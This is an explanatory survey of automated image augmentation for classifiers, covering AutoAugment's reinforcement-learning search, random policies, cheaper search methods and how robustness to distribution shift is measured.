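# Searched and randomized image augmentation policies: AutoAugment, RandAugment and accuracy under distribution shift

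## What an augmentation policy is and how accuracy under shift is measured

Data augmentation means training a program on altered copies of its examples. In image classification, a neural network learns from labelled photographs to name what a new photograph contains. Programmers shift the training photographs slightly, mirror them, tilt them or change their colours, and keep the labels the same. Yang, Sinnott and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification*, trace the practice back to LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten and printed characters. They report that augmentation cut the error of AlexNet, a 2012 network, by about one percentage point. The reduction can be much larger on small datasets. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, reports that one early network had a test error of 18% without augmentation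 and 11% with it.

An augmentation policy determines which alterations a training image receives, how often and how strongly. For years people wrote these policies by hand. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph et al., 2018) replaced this with an automatic search, which took an estimated 15,000 GPU hours for the largest of its datasets. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph et al., 2019) matched or beat those results on the same dataset with alterations drawn at random, after trying only a few settings. This raises the questions of whether a search finds anything that random choice does not, and whether a policy that improves accuracy on ordinary test images also helps on images from a different source, such as another camera or hospital.

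### One picture and three operations

A training image might be a colour photograph of a ship at sea, labelled "ship". The operation *rotate* might turn it by ten degrees. *Color* fades the colours towards grey or makes them stronger. *Posterize* reduces the number of bits that store each pixel. An ordinary image has 8 bits for each colour channel, which allows 256 levels each of red, green and blue. At 4 bits per channel, only 16 levels remain, so a smooth evening sky breaks up into flat bands.

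A person still sees a ship in all three versions. A network trained on them, each labeled "ship", has to learn to give the same answer despite the tilt, the tint and the banding. Cubuk and colleagues describe this as teaching the network invariances, and note that it can be easier than building them into the network's architecture. Training usually runs over the whole dataset many times, and the software alters each picture afresh on every pass, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. The finished network classifies new images without these alterations, so augmentation adds no computation when the network is in use.

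Augmentation depends on the label staying correct. Turning an image of a 6 upside down without changing its label gives the network a 9 labelled "6". Yang and colleagues call an operation safe when it preserves the label, and they point out that safety depends on the operation's strength as well as its type. A small sideways shift leaves a ship recognizable, but a large one can push it out of the frame. Changing a ship's colour matters little, but a colour change can make the label wrong when colour distinguishes two classes.

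Whether an alteration is safe also depends on the data. Mirroring pictures left to right helps on everyday objects but not on handwritten digits. Many of the successful policies that AutoAugment found for house numbers invert the image's colours, but almost none of those it found for photographs of animals and vehicles do. Cubuk and colleagues attribute the difference to house numbers being as legible in white on black as in black on white. Observations like these were the original argument for a search, because if every dataset has its own safe alterations, a policy fitted to the dataset should beat a general one.

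An altered picture, such as a posterized one, does not have to look like something a camera would produce. Cubuk and colleagues remark in the RandAugment paper that alterations that take images outside the range of the training data can still improve generalization. Some methods also depart from the rule about labels. AutoAugment's list of operations includes SamplePairing, which blends a second image faintly into the first and keeps only the first image's label.

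### Operations, magnitudes and augmentation spaces

An *operation* is a single image transformation, and its *magnitude* is the strength of that transformation. RandAugment uses 14 operations, of which 13 come from AutoAugment and the other, *identity*, leaves the image unchanged. The table gives AutoAugment's magnitude ranges for images 331 pixels wide.

| Operation | What it does | Range |
|---|---|---|
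| identity | leaves the image unchanged | none |
| autoContrast | stretches the contrast until the darkest pixel is black and the lightest white | none |
| equalize | evens out the histogram, so that dark, middling and light tones are about equally common | none |
| rotate | turns the image | up to 30 degrees either way |
| solarize | inverts all pixels above a brightness threshold | threshold from 0 to 256 |
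| color | weakens or strengthens the colours (0 is black and white, 1 the original) | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| posterize | stores each pixel with fewer bits | 4 to 8 bits |
| contrast | weakens or strengthens the contrast (0 is plain grey, 1 the original) | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| brightness | darkens or lightens the image (0 is black, 1 the original) | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| sharpness | blurs or sharpens the image (0 is blurred, 1 the original) | 0.1 to 1.9 |
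| shear-x | slants the image along the horizontal axis | rate up to 0.3 either way |
| shear-y | slants the image along the vertical axis | rate up to 0.3 either way |
| translate-x | shifts the image sideways | up to 150 pixels either way |
| translate-y | shifts the image up or down | up to 150 pixels either way |

Degrees, bits and pixels are not comparable, so the methods put them all on one integer scale, but that scale differs between papers. In RandAugment it runs from 0 to 10, where 10 is the far end of each operation's range, so a magnitude of 5 turns an image by 15 degrees. *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) divides the same rotation range into steps from 0 to 30, so a magnitude of 5 means only 5 degrees. Some of the RandAugment experiments keep the same step size as the 0-to-10 scale but use magnitudes up to 30, well beyond the ranges in the table.

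The operations and their permitted magnitudes make up the *augmentation space*, and a policy is a rule for drawing from it. A simple policy is to pick one of the 14 operations with equal probability for each image and apply it at magnitude 5. A more elaborate one could give each operation its own probability and magnitude, or fix the order in which two operations are applied.

People choose the space of operations and ranges from which a program picks a policy. RandAugment dropped colour inversion, SamplePairing and Cutout (a grey square laid over part of the image) from AutoAugment's 16 operations. For one of their spaces, Müller and Hutter kept RandAugment's 14 operations but widened the ranges, so that *rotate* reaches 135 degrees and *posterize* goes down to 2 bits. Much of the knowledge about which alterations are safe goes into these choices, before any search begins, so a fair comparison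 between a searched policy and a random one must draw both from the same space.

### The datasets

Four image datasets recur in nearly all of this research. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship, and 50,000 of them are for training. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* lists 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 extra images. ImageNet is by far the most varied of the four, and its standard training set has over 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition based on it.

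### Clean accuracy and two kinds of shift

Each of these datasets comes with test images held back from training. They are unaltered and come from the same source as the training images. A network's *clean accuracy* is the share of these test images it classifies correctly. Nearly every automatic augmentation method aims to raise clean accuracy. AutoAugment's search, for example, scores a candidate policy by the accuracy of a small network on held-out images from the same dataset.

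The images a model is used on often differ from those it was trained on, and researchers imitate this in two ways. In a *synthetic shift*, they alter the test images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard example, ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, compression faults and similar damage to ImageNet's test photographs. Such tests are easy to run and exactly repeatable. Their weakness for testing augmentation is that the test alterations can resemble the training ones. For instance, ImageNet-C and RandAugment both change brightness and contrast.

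A *natural shift* comes from how the images were collected, without any alteration of their pixels. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site, pictures from a similar period and the same instructions to paid labellers. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best network dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random variation in which 10,000 images were chosen accounts for only about one point either way.

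Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder for the networks. If years of tuning on the old test images had inflated the old scores, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. The new photographs do not seem to be harder for people, who scored about the same on both sets in a later experiment. Larger natural shifts arise when images come from a different camera or hospital. Researchers still use both small and large shifts. For example, *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) tests a new network design on ImageNetV2 and on tissue slides from hospitals held out of training.

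### Effective and relative robustness

Accuracy under shift is harder to interpret than clean accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on ordinary test images and 75% on shifted ones, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but Taori and colleagues call the first more robust because its accuracy drops by 5 points under the shift, compared with 14 for the second.

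A comparison of the two drops is still not quite enough, because the size of the drop changes with clean accuracy even among ordinary models. On ImageNetV2 the results of Recht and colleagues lie close to a straight line:

accuracy on the new images = 1.11 × accuracy on the old images − 20.2

All values are in percentage points. Because the line's slope is greater than 1, a more accurate model tends to lose slightly less accuracy under shift, even if no one has worked on its robustness. Robustness should therefore be measured by how far a model departs from this line.

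*Effective robustness* is that departure. For a model f, with clean accuracy acc₁(f) and accuracy under shift acc₂(f),

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where β(x) is the accuracy under shift that an ordinary model with clean accuracy x would reach. To find β, Taori and colleagues took 78 ImageNet models that had no special training for robustness and no extra training data, and fitted a line through their pairs of accuracies. They fitted it after a logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy a by ln(a/(1 − a)). The transformation stretches the ends of the scale, where one more point is harder to win, and it gave the best fit.

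The ImageNetV2 line can stand in for β in the example of the two models, though this means extending it somewhat beyond the models it was fitted to. An ordinary model with 80% accuracy on the original images would reach 68.6% on the shifted ones. The first model reaches 75%, so its effective robustness is +6.4 points. An ordinary model at 90% would reach 79.7%, but the second model reaches only 76%, which gives it an effective robustness of −3.7 points.

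Under this formula, a method can raise accuracy under shift and still have no effective robustness. Suppose a network on the line scores 76% on the old images and 64.2% on the new ones, and a new augmentation policy raises these to 78% and 66.4%. The 2.2-point gain on the new images is useful, but the line also gives 66.4% for an ordinary model at 78%, so ρ is still zero. A better architecture with the same clean accuracy would have brought the same gain, and there is no evidence that the policy helped with the shift in particular.

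*Relative robustness* measures that plain gain. If f′ is the model with the method and f the same model without it,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

In the case above τ is +2.2. Measuring τ guards against the opposite error, which is to credit a method that moves a model above the line by making it worse. Suppose the same network falls from 76% to 66% on the old images and from 64.2% to 58% on the new ones. An ordinary model at 66% would reach only 53.1% on the new images, so ρ is +4.9, but the network now gets more images wrong on both sets and τ is −6.2. Something like this happens in practice with adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images with tiny alterations computed to make it misclassify them. On a test with neighbouring video frames, Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard network, had an average ρ of +4.3 points and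 an average τ of −8.5.

They therefore say a useful method should have both a positive τ and a positive ρ. A positive τ means the model became more accurate on the shifted images, and a positive ρ means it improved by more than its clean accuracy accounts for. A policy that raised the network's clean accuracy from 76% to 78% and its shifted accuracy from 64.2% to 68% would meet both conditions, with τ at +3.8 and ρ at +1.6.

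Small values of ρ may mean little, because models trained without any robustness treatment also scatter around the line. On ImageNetV2, for example, the plain ResNet-50 is 0.77 points below it and GoogLeNet, an older network, is 1.01 points above. The line fits less well on some other test sets. Taori and colleagues also acknowledge that the right baseline may depend on factors besides clean accuracy, such as architecture. The safest comparison is between versions of one network that differ only in their augmentation.

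If a policy is chosen to raise clean accuracy, the line already predicts a positive τ under natural shift. A positive ρ would mean that accuracy under shift is higher than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that most techniques in use at the time did not achieve this.

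## AutoAugment: learning a policy by reinforcement learning

In 2018, researchers training networks on ImageNet still augmented their images much as AlexNet's builders had in 2012, with random crops, mirroring and small colour changes. Cubuk and colleagues observed that far more work had gone into network architectures than into augmentation. That June, Cubuk and Zoph (2018) presented their alternative, an automatic search for augmentation policies, in the Google AI blog post *Improving Deep Learning Performance with AutoAugment*.

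Yang and colleagues trace automatic augmentation to TANDA, a 2017 method, and AutoAugment adapted TANDA's way of describing a policy. Its search method came from neural architecture search, in which a program proposes network designs, trains each one, and uses the resulting accuracies to propose better designs. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. AutoAugment's score is based only on clean accuracy, not on accuracy under distribution shift.

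### The space of policies

During the search, a policy consists of five sub-policies, each with two operations in a fixed order. Each operation has a magnitude and a probability of being applied. Whenever a training image comes up, the software picks one of the five sub-policies uniformly at random and applies it to the image.

There are 16 operations to choose from, including colour inversion (*invert*). The magnitude takes one of 10 values and the probability one of 11, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A single operation with its two settings therefore has 16 × 10 × 11 = 1,760 possible forms, and a sub-policy of two operations has 1,760², or about 3.1 million. Five sub-policies contain ten operations, so the number of possible policies is

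(16 × 10 × 11)¹⁰ = 1,760¹⁰ ≈ 2.9 × 10³².

Many of these policies are duplicates. *Invert*, *equalize* and *autoContrast* ignore their magnitude, so all ten magnitude settings give the same result. An operation with probability 0 does nothing, whatever its other settings. The order of the five sub-policies doesn't matter either, because the software picks among them at random. Removing the duplicates leaves about 10²⁹ policies, still far too many to try one by one.

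### One house number and one sub-policy

Cubuk and colleagues illustrate the format with a policy the search found on SVHN, the house-number dataset. Its first sub-policy is *shear-x* with probability 0.9 and magnitude 7, followed by *invert* with probability 0.8. Readers can trace an image through these two steps in the released code, TensorFlow's *augmentation_transforms.py* (2018).

For example, the input might be a 32-by-32-pixel picture of a white 4 on a dark blue plate. The code draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.35, and applies the shear because 0.35 is below 0.9. The magnitude sets the shear rate at seven tenths of the maximum of 0.3, or 0.21, and the code chooses left or right with equal probability. Each row of pixels then shifts sideways by 0.21 pixels more than the row above it. The top row stays in place, the bottom row moves about 6.5 pixels, and the upright stroke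 of the 4 leans about 12 degrees.

The code now draws a second number for *invert*. If it is below 0.8, every brightness value v becomes 255 − v, so the white 4 turns nearly black and the dark blue plate turns pale yellow. The code fills the empty wedge that the shear left at the side of the picture with the dataset's average colour, or with white if an inversion follows, and keeps the label "4".

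With these probabilities, the sub-policy both shears and inverts an image 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). It shears without inverting 18% of the time, inverts without shearing 8% of the time, and leaves the image unchanged 2% of the time. On the next pass through the dataset, the same image will probably go through a different sub-policy, and even if it gets the same one, the shear may go in the opposite direction.

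The integer scale works differently for *color*, *contrast*, *brightness* and *sharpness*. The code converts magnitude 0 to a factor of 0.1 and magnitude 10 to a factor of 1.9, so magnitude 5 gives a factor of 1 and leaves the image unchanged. *Color* at magnitude 0 is one of the strongest settings and makes the image almost black and white.

### How the search learns

A recurrent neural network called the *controller* generates each policy one step at a time, carrying information forward from earlier steps. A policy takes 30 steps, because each of its ten operations needs a type, a probability and a magnitude. At each step the controller outputs a probability for every available option, such as each of the 16 operation types. The program samples one option from these probabilities and feeds it back into the controller as the input for the next step, so the probabilities for a magnitude can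 depend on the operation it belongs to.

The program then tests the complete policy by training a small classifier, the *child model*, from scratch on images augmented with the policy. The child model's accuracy on held-out validation images is the reward, R.

Neural networks normally learn by calculating how the result would change if each of their outputs changed a little. That calculation fails here, since there is no small step between *rotate* and *invert*. A policy-gradient method avoids the problem by adjusting the probabilities of the choices. (The "policy" in its name is the controller's rule for choosing, a different thing from an augmentation policy.) The probability that the controller produces a particular augmentation policy is the product of the probabilities of its 30 choices:

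P = p(choice 1) × p(choice 2 | choice 1) × … × p(choice 30 | choices 1 to 29).

The method then changes the controller's weights θ in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇θ log P,

where b is a running average of earlier rewards. The gradient ∇θ log P is the direction in which the weights must move to make this policy more likely. Suppose recent child models have averaged 84.0% and the present one reaches 84.8%. Then R − b is positive and the update makes the policy slightly more likely. If the child model had reached only 83%, the same formula would have made it less likely. A single reward gives no hint of which of the 30 choices helped. Over thousands of policies, however, a useful operation turns up more often in the better ones, and its probability rises.

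Cubuk and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update can go. In the usual version, PPO divides a policy's probability after the update by its probability before, and stops rewarding an increase once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Such a limit is useful when rewards are noisy, because it helps keep one lucky result from redirecting the whole search. The rewards are noisy here because a child model's accuracy depends partly on its random starting weights and on the random alterations made to its images.

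The controller generates about 15,000 policies for each dataset. The program then combines the sub-policies of the five policies with the highest rewards into a single list of 25, which is the final augmentation policy.

Cubuk and colleagues tested whether using more sub-policies improves accuracy. They drew random sets of different sizes from a pool of 500 good sub-policies, five sets for each size, and trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with each set for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Validation accuracy rose with the number of sub-policies up to about 20. They attribute this to diversity, since the network trains on more versions of each photograph. Because the sets were drawn at random, the improvement came from adding more good sub-policies, without any search for the best combination.

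### Proxy tasks and cost

Training 15,000 large networks on full datasets would have been infeasible, so the search used proxy tasks. The child model was a Wide-ResNet-40-2, a fairly small 40-layer network, trained on a small part of each dataset. The search times below are estimates for NVIDIA's P100 graphics processor. The last column divides them by 15,000.

| Dataset | Training images in the proxy task | Epochs | GPU-hours | GPU time per policy |
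|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 120 | 5,000 | 20 minutes |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 120 | 1,000 | 4 minutes |
| ImageNet | 6,000, from 120 of the 1,000 classes | 200 | 15,000 | 1 hour |

The ImageNet search would have taken one processor about 20 months. It doesn't need to be repeated, because anyone can use the published policy.

Cubuk and colleagues found that, for a fixed training time, training child models for more epochs was more useful than training them on more images. The policy applies its sub-policies at random, so a network must train on each one repeatedly before it benefits. They estimate that a child model with five sub-policies needs more than 80 to 100 epochs for this. At 120 epochs, each image goes through each sub-policy 24 times on average.

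A much shorter test can be nearly worthless. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) scored thousands of augmentation programs after one epoch, then retrained about 40 of the best-scoring ones on each dataset for 20 epochs and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.76 on SVHN but practically zero on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a ResNet. The candidate with the highest of several thousand noisy scores also tends to have been lucky. On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared the top scorers from 6,000 random combinations with four sets of candidates written by language models. The top random combinations had the highest average score after one epoch but the lowest average accuracy after 20. AutoAugment's choice of the best five policies out of 15,000 carries the same risk, although 120 epochs of training make its scores much more reliable.

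Training the child model for longer does not remove the other differences between the proxy task and the real one. Yang and colleagues write that the RandAugment paper later found that a policy's effect depends on the sizes of the network and the training set.

### What the search chose

Cubuk and colleagues published the finished policy for each dataset. Each has 25 sub-policies and therefore 50 places for an operation. A count of the operations in them gives:

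| Operations | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *equalize*, *autoContrast* | 16 | 9 | 19 |
| *color*, *contrast*, *brightness*, *sharpness*, *solarize*, *posterize* | 21 | 6 | 21 |
| *invert* | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| *shear-x*, *shear-y* | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| *rotate* | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| *translate-x*, *translate-y* | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet policies mostly change colour and tone, while the SVHN policy relies on shears and inversion. The probabilities widen this difference. The three *invert* entries in the CIFAR-10 policy have probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so that policy inverts fewer than 1% of training images, compared with about 30% for the SVHN policy.

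Both preferences make sense for house numbers. Digits stay legible when their colours are inverted, and they often look slanted in the photographs, so learning to ignore slant helps a network on the test images. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Cubuk and colleagues report the preference for colour operations without explaining it. One plausible reason is that the same kind of animal or vehicle appears under very different light. Geometric operations also have less to add on CIFAR-10, because the standard augmentation already moves and mirrors the images.

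The finished policies also contain operations that do little or nothing. One CIFAR-10 sub-policy includes *invert* with probability 0, and others apply *equalize* twice in a row, though the second pass changes very little because the histogram is already even. In the ImageNet policy, five of the 25 sub-policies are exact copies of others, so only 20 are distinct. None of the three policies uses Cutout or SamplePairing. The search evidently found which kinds of operations suit each dataset, but the individual settings look much less carefully optimized. If those settings mattered a great deal, 15,000 trials should have replaced the useless ones.

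### Clean accuracy

Cubuk and colleagues tested the finished policies by training full-sized networks on CIFAR with three kinds of augmentation. The first was the standard mirroring and random crops. The second added Cutout with a square 16 pixels wide, and the third also applied the AutoAugment policy between the standard steps and Cutout. They tuned the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for the standard augmentation and kept those settings for AutoAugment, so the comparison does not favour the new method. The table gives test error in percent. All rows but the second are for Wide-ResNet-28-10, a network with 28 very wide layers.

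| Test | Standard | With Cutout | With AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 training images | 18.8 | 16.5 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8 | 18.4 | 17.1 |
| SVHN | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| SVHN, 1,000 training images | 13.2 | 32.5 | 8.2 |

The AutoAugment column includes Cutout in every row except the last, where Cubuk and colleagues left it out because it was so harmful. Of the improvement from 3.9% to 2.6% on CIFAR-10, Cutout alone accounts for 0.8 points and the searched policy adds 0.5. PyramidNet's 1.5% error beat the dataset's previous record of 2.1%.

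The gains were largest where training images were scarce. AutoAugment reached an error of 10.0% with a different network, Shake-Shake, trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. The best semi-supervised method at the time, which also learned from 46,000 unlabeled images, had an error of 10.55%.

On ImageNet, the baseline included mirroring and random colour distortions, and training lasted 270 epochs. Neither the baseline nor AutoAugment used Cutout. AutoAugment raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6% for ResNet-50 and from 78.5% to 80.0% for the deeper ResNet-200. The largest network, AmoebaNet-C, gained less, from 83.1% to 83.5%. Removing the baseline's colour distortions made no difference when the AutoAugment policy was used, presumably because the policy itself often changes colours.

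Later methods have improved on these figures only modestly. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (Xiao, Yu and Yu, 2025) compiles published results for more than a dozen of them. On CIFAR-10 with Wide-ResNet-28-10, accuracies range from 97.0% to 97.9%, with AutoAugment near the middle at 97.4%. On CIFAR-100, AutoAugment reaches 82.9% and the best method 84.6%. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, AutoAugment reaches 77.6% and the best comparable result is 78.3%. Training settings vary between papers, so differences of a few tenths of a point may not be due to augmentation.

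All these results come from long training runs. Shrestha and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for only 20 epochs, with AutoAugment at its software library's default settings. It reached 75.4% on CIFAR-10, against 76.6% without augmentation, and 41.8% on CIFAR-100, against 43.4%. AutoAugment helped only on SVHN, where it reached 94.8%, against 93.5%. These are single runs, so gaps of about one point are weak evidence, but they agree with what Cubuk and colleagues found about the number of epochs a policy needs. Strong random alterations slow learning at first, and a short run ends before the benefit appears.

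### Policies on datasets they were not made for

For the CIFAR-100 results above, Cubuk and colleagues reused the CIFAR-10 policy instead of searching for a new one. They also applied the ImageNet policy to five smaller datasets, most of which require fine distinctions, such as between car models or between cat and dog breeds. For each dataset, they trained Inception v4 from scratch for 1,000 epochs, both with the standard ImageNet augmentation alone and with the policy added.

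| Dataset | Training images | Error, standard augmentation (%) | Error, ImageNet policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 102 Flowers | 2,040 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Caltech-101 | 3,060 | 19.4 | 13.1 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 3,680 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 6,667 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

The policy removed 18% to 32% of the errors, with the largest reductions on the two smallest datasets. On Stanford Cars, it beat the previous record error rate of 5.9%, set by a network pretrained on ImageNet.

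Anyone with a new dataset can therefore try a published policy without running a search. But this result fits less well with the original reason for searching, which was that every dataset needs its own policy. A policy for a thousand kinds of everyday object also worked well on flowers and aircraft. Perhaps most colour photographs benefit from similar alterations, or perhaps almost any reasonable mixture of these operations would have helped, whichever dataset it came from. The five experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because Cubuk and colleagues did not train the same network with a random policy from the same space.

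One experiment does favour fitting the policy to the dataset. When Cubuk and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 policy on SVHN, it improved only slightly on the standard augmentation, and the policy found on SVHN did better. House numbers differ from the images in the other datasets in the ways that the operation counts reflect, so a search has the most to gain on SVHN.

### Searched policies against random ones

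Cubuk and colleagues tested the value of the search on CIFAR-10 by keeping the operations of the finished policy but randomizing all the probabilities and magnitudes. They trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 with each of 20 such versions, and the average error was 3.0%, compared with 2.6% for the original policy. When they also drew the operations at random, the average rose to 3.1%. The standard deviation was about 0.1 points in both experiments, so the gaps of 0.4 and 0.5 points from the original policy are clearly more than noise. The difference between the two random versions is too small to show that the searched choice of operations mattered.

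Random policies reached 3.1% error, the same as Cutout alone, though Cubuk and colleagues count this as an improvement over the 3.9% of standard augmentation. The random-policy runs very probably included Cutout too, because the main CIFAR runs apply it after the policy and Cubuk and colleagues describe the training procedure for the random policies as the same as before. This is consistent with the later RandAugment paper, where they list Cutout among the default augmentations for every method they compare on CIFAR. If the runs did include Cutout, random policies added nothing to it on average, and the entire 0.5-point gain over Cutout came from the search.

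An independent repetition gives the search much less credit. For *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019), researchers retrained several networks on CIFAR-10 with the released AutoAugment code and added eight random policies as a control. These are their test errors in percent:

| Network | Cutout alone | Random policies, mean (range) | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 2.89 | 2.81 (2.67–2.97) | 2.71 |
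| Shake-Shake, smaller version | 3.03 | 2.70 (2.46–2.85) | 2.59 |
| Shake-Shake, larger version | 2.50 | 2.24 (2.02–2.40) | 2.16 |

Here the average random policy beats Cutout on every network. It achieves about three quarters of AutoAugment's gain over Cutout on the two Shake-Shake networks, and a little under half on Wide-ResNet. AutoAugment's error is about 0.1 percentage points lower than the average random policy's, a difference of roughly ten of the 10,000 test images. For every network, two of the eight random policies had a lower error than AutoAugment. Some of that is luck, because the lowest of eight noisy results will look better than it is. Still, a policy found with 5,000 GPU-hours of search should beat a handful of random ones more clearly than this.

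The two experiments report similar errors for AutoAugment and differ mainly on the random policies. With Wide-ResNet, the random policies averaged 3.1% error in the original experiment and 2.81% in the repetition. Different ways of drawing the random policies or small differences in training could explain this. *Faster AutoAugment* (2019), which introduced a search that needs less computation, reports results closer to the repetition. On the same network, its trained policies had 2.6% error and random ones 2.7%, averaged over three runs. On CIFAR-10, searching therefore probably reduces error by closer to 0.1 percentage points than 0.5.

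The survey also tested another simple baseline, which combined Cutout with mixup, a method that blends two training images and their labels. This combination had a higher error than AutoAugment on Wide-ResNet (2.95% compared with 2.71%) but a lower error on PyramidNet (1.51% compared with 1.62%). Adding mixup to AutoAugment reduced the PyramidNet error to 1.33%, so the searched policy still contributed something that Cutout and mixup lacked.

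Reinforcement learning is not essential to the search either. Cubuk and colleagues suggested that other algorithms might do better, and Geng, Xu and colleagues (2018) tried one in *Learning Data Augmentation Policies Using Augmented Random Search*. They kept the five sub-policies of two operations each but described a policy by 30 continuous numbers. Their program shifts these numbers in random directions, trains a child model for each shift, and moves towards the directions that scored best. With Wide-ResNet-28-10, the resulting policy had an error of 2.33%, compared with 2.68% for AutoAugment in the first version of its paper. However, Geng and colleagues repeated their search 100 times with different settings, and they describe the reward as coming from "the test set". If those were CIFAR-10's own test images, the policy was selected using the same images that measured its final error,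 and 2.33% is too optimistic.

All of these random controls used CIFAR-10, where the best networks make so few mistakes that a difference of a tenth of a point is hard to measure. The ImageNet search took three times as much computation, but Cubuk and colleagues compared AutoAugment there only with the standard augmentation. Their 1.3-point gain for ResNet-50 therefore combines the effects of the search and of a richer set of operations.

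## Cheaper ways to search for a policy

AutoAugment's search takes a lot of compute because it trains a new network from scratch for each of 15,000 policies. Yang and colleagues divide automatic augmentation methods into three parts: a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function that scores the candidates. The methods of 2019 and 2020 kept AutoAugment's operations almost unchanged and replaced the other two parts. On CIFAR-10, this cut the search from 5,000 GPU-hours to a few hours, and in one case to a quarter of an hour. Several of these methods also stopped optimizing the validation accuracy of a network trained with the policy. They use different objectives instead, two of which are nearly opposite.

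### Fast AutoAugment: no retraining

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fast AutoAugment*, split the training images into two parts, D_M and D_A. They train a network on D_M and then freeze it. The program alters the images in D_A with a candidate policy T and measures how well the frozen network classifies the result. It looks for

T* = argmax over T of R(θ* | T(D_A)),

where θ* stands for the frozen weights and R for accuracy. In practice the program minimizes the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

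Suppose D_A contains a photograph of a ship that the network wasn't trained on. If the network still recognizes the ship after the image is tilted ten degrees, the tilt scores well. If the network classifies the ship as a truck after the image is posterized to very few bits, posterizing scores badly. Lim and colleagues call this method density matching. It aims to make the altered images follow the same distribution as real ones, as if they were photographs missing from the training set. Comparing two distributions of images directly is impractical, so the method uses the frozen network's performance instead.

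Scoring a policy this way takes one pass through the held-out images and no training. Lim and colleagues train one network for each of five different splits and run two rounds of 200 candidates on each split, scoring 2,000 policies in total. A Bayesian optimizer chooses new candidates using a statistical model of which settings have given low losses so far. The program merges the ten best policies from every round and trains the final network on the whole training set with the merged collection.

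The objective does not reward variety, which is the usual reason for augmenting images. A policy that never applies any operation scores well, because it leaves the held-out images unchanged and the frozen network already classifies those well. Variety has to come from merging many policies. Lim and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR kept improving up to 100 to 125 sub-policies, compared with about 20 in AutoAugment's own test.

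The method can also search with the final network on the full dataset, without a proxy task. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the error only slightly. For PyramidNet, the direct search took up to 780 GPU-hours and gave an error of 1.7%, compared with 1.8% for a policy from a 3.5-hour search with a small network and 1.5% for AutoAugment's policy. *Data Augmentation For Small Object using Fast AutoAugment* (2025) still uses the criterion, applying it to policies for copying and pasting small objects in training images for object detection.

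### Population Based Augmentation: a schedule

AutoAugment and Fast AutoAugment both produce a policy that stays the same throughout training. Ho, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Population Based Augmentation*, instead search for a schedule, in which the probabilities and magnitudes change from epoch to epoch. They argue that finding a schedule takes less compute, although there are far more schedules than fixed policies. Augmentation has most of its effect late in training, so testing a fixed policy fairly requires a nearly complete training run. Schedules that differ only in their later epochs can share the training for the earlier ones, so they don't each need a separate full run.

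The search trains 16 small networks in parallel on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each network has its own policy of 60 settings, two probabilities and two magnitudes for each of 15 operations, all starting at zero. After every three epochs, the program compares the networks on validation images and replaces the weights and settings of each network in the bottom quarter with those of a network in the top quarter. It then moves most of the copied settings by up to three steps and redraws about a fifth at random. After 200 epochs, the history of the best network's settings is the schedule.

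This amounts to 3,200 epochs of training, compared with about 1.8 million for AutoAugment. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, Ho and colleagues estimate the cost at $7.50 rather than $7,500. They also tried plain random search with the same small network. More than 250 random trials were needed before the best could be expected to approach the result of one run with 16 networks. This comparison shows how quickly a search finds a good policy, but not how much accuracy a full-sized network loses by using a random policy chosen without any search.

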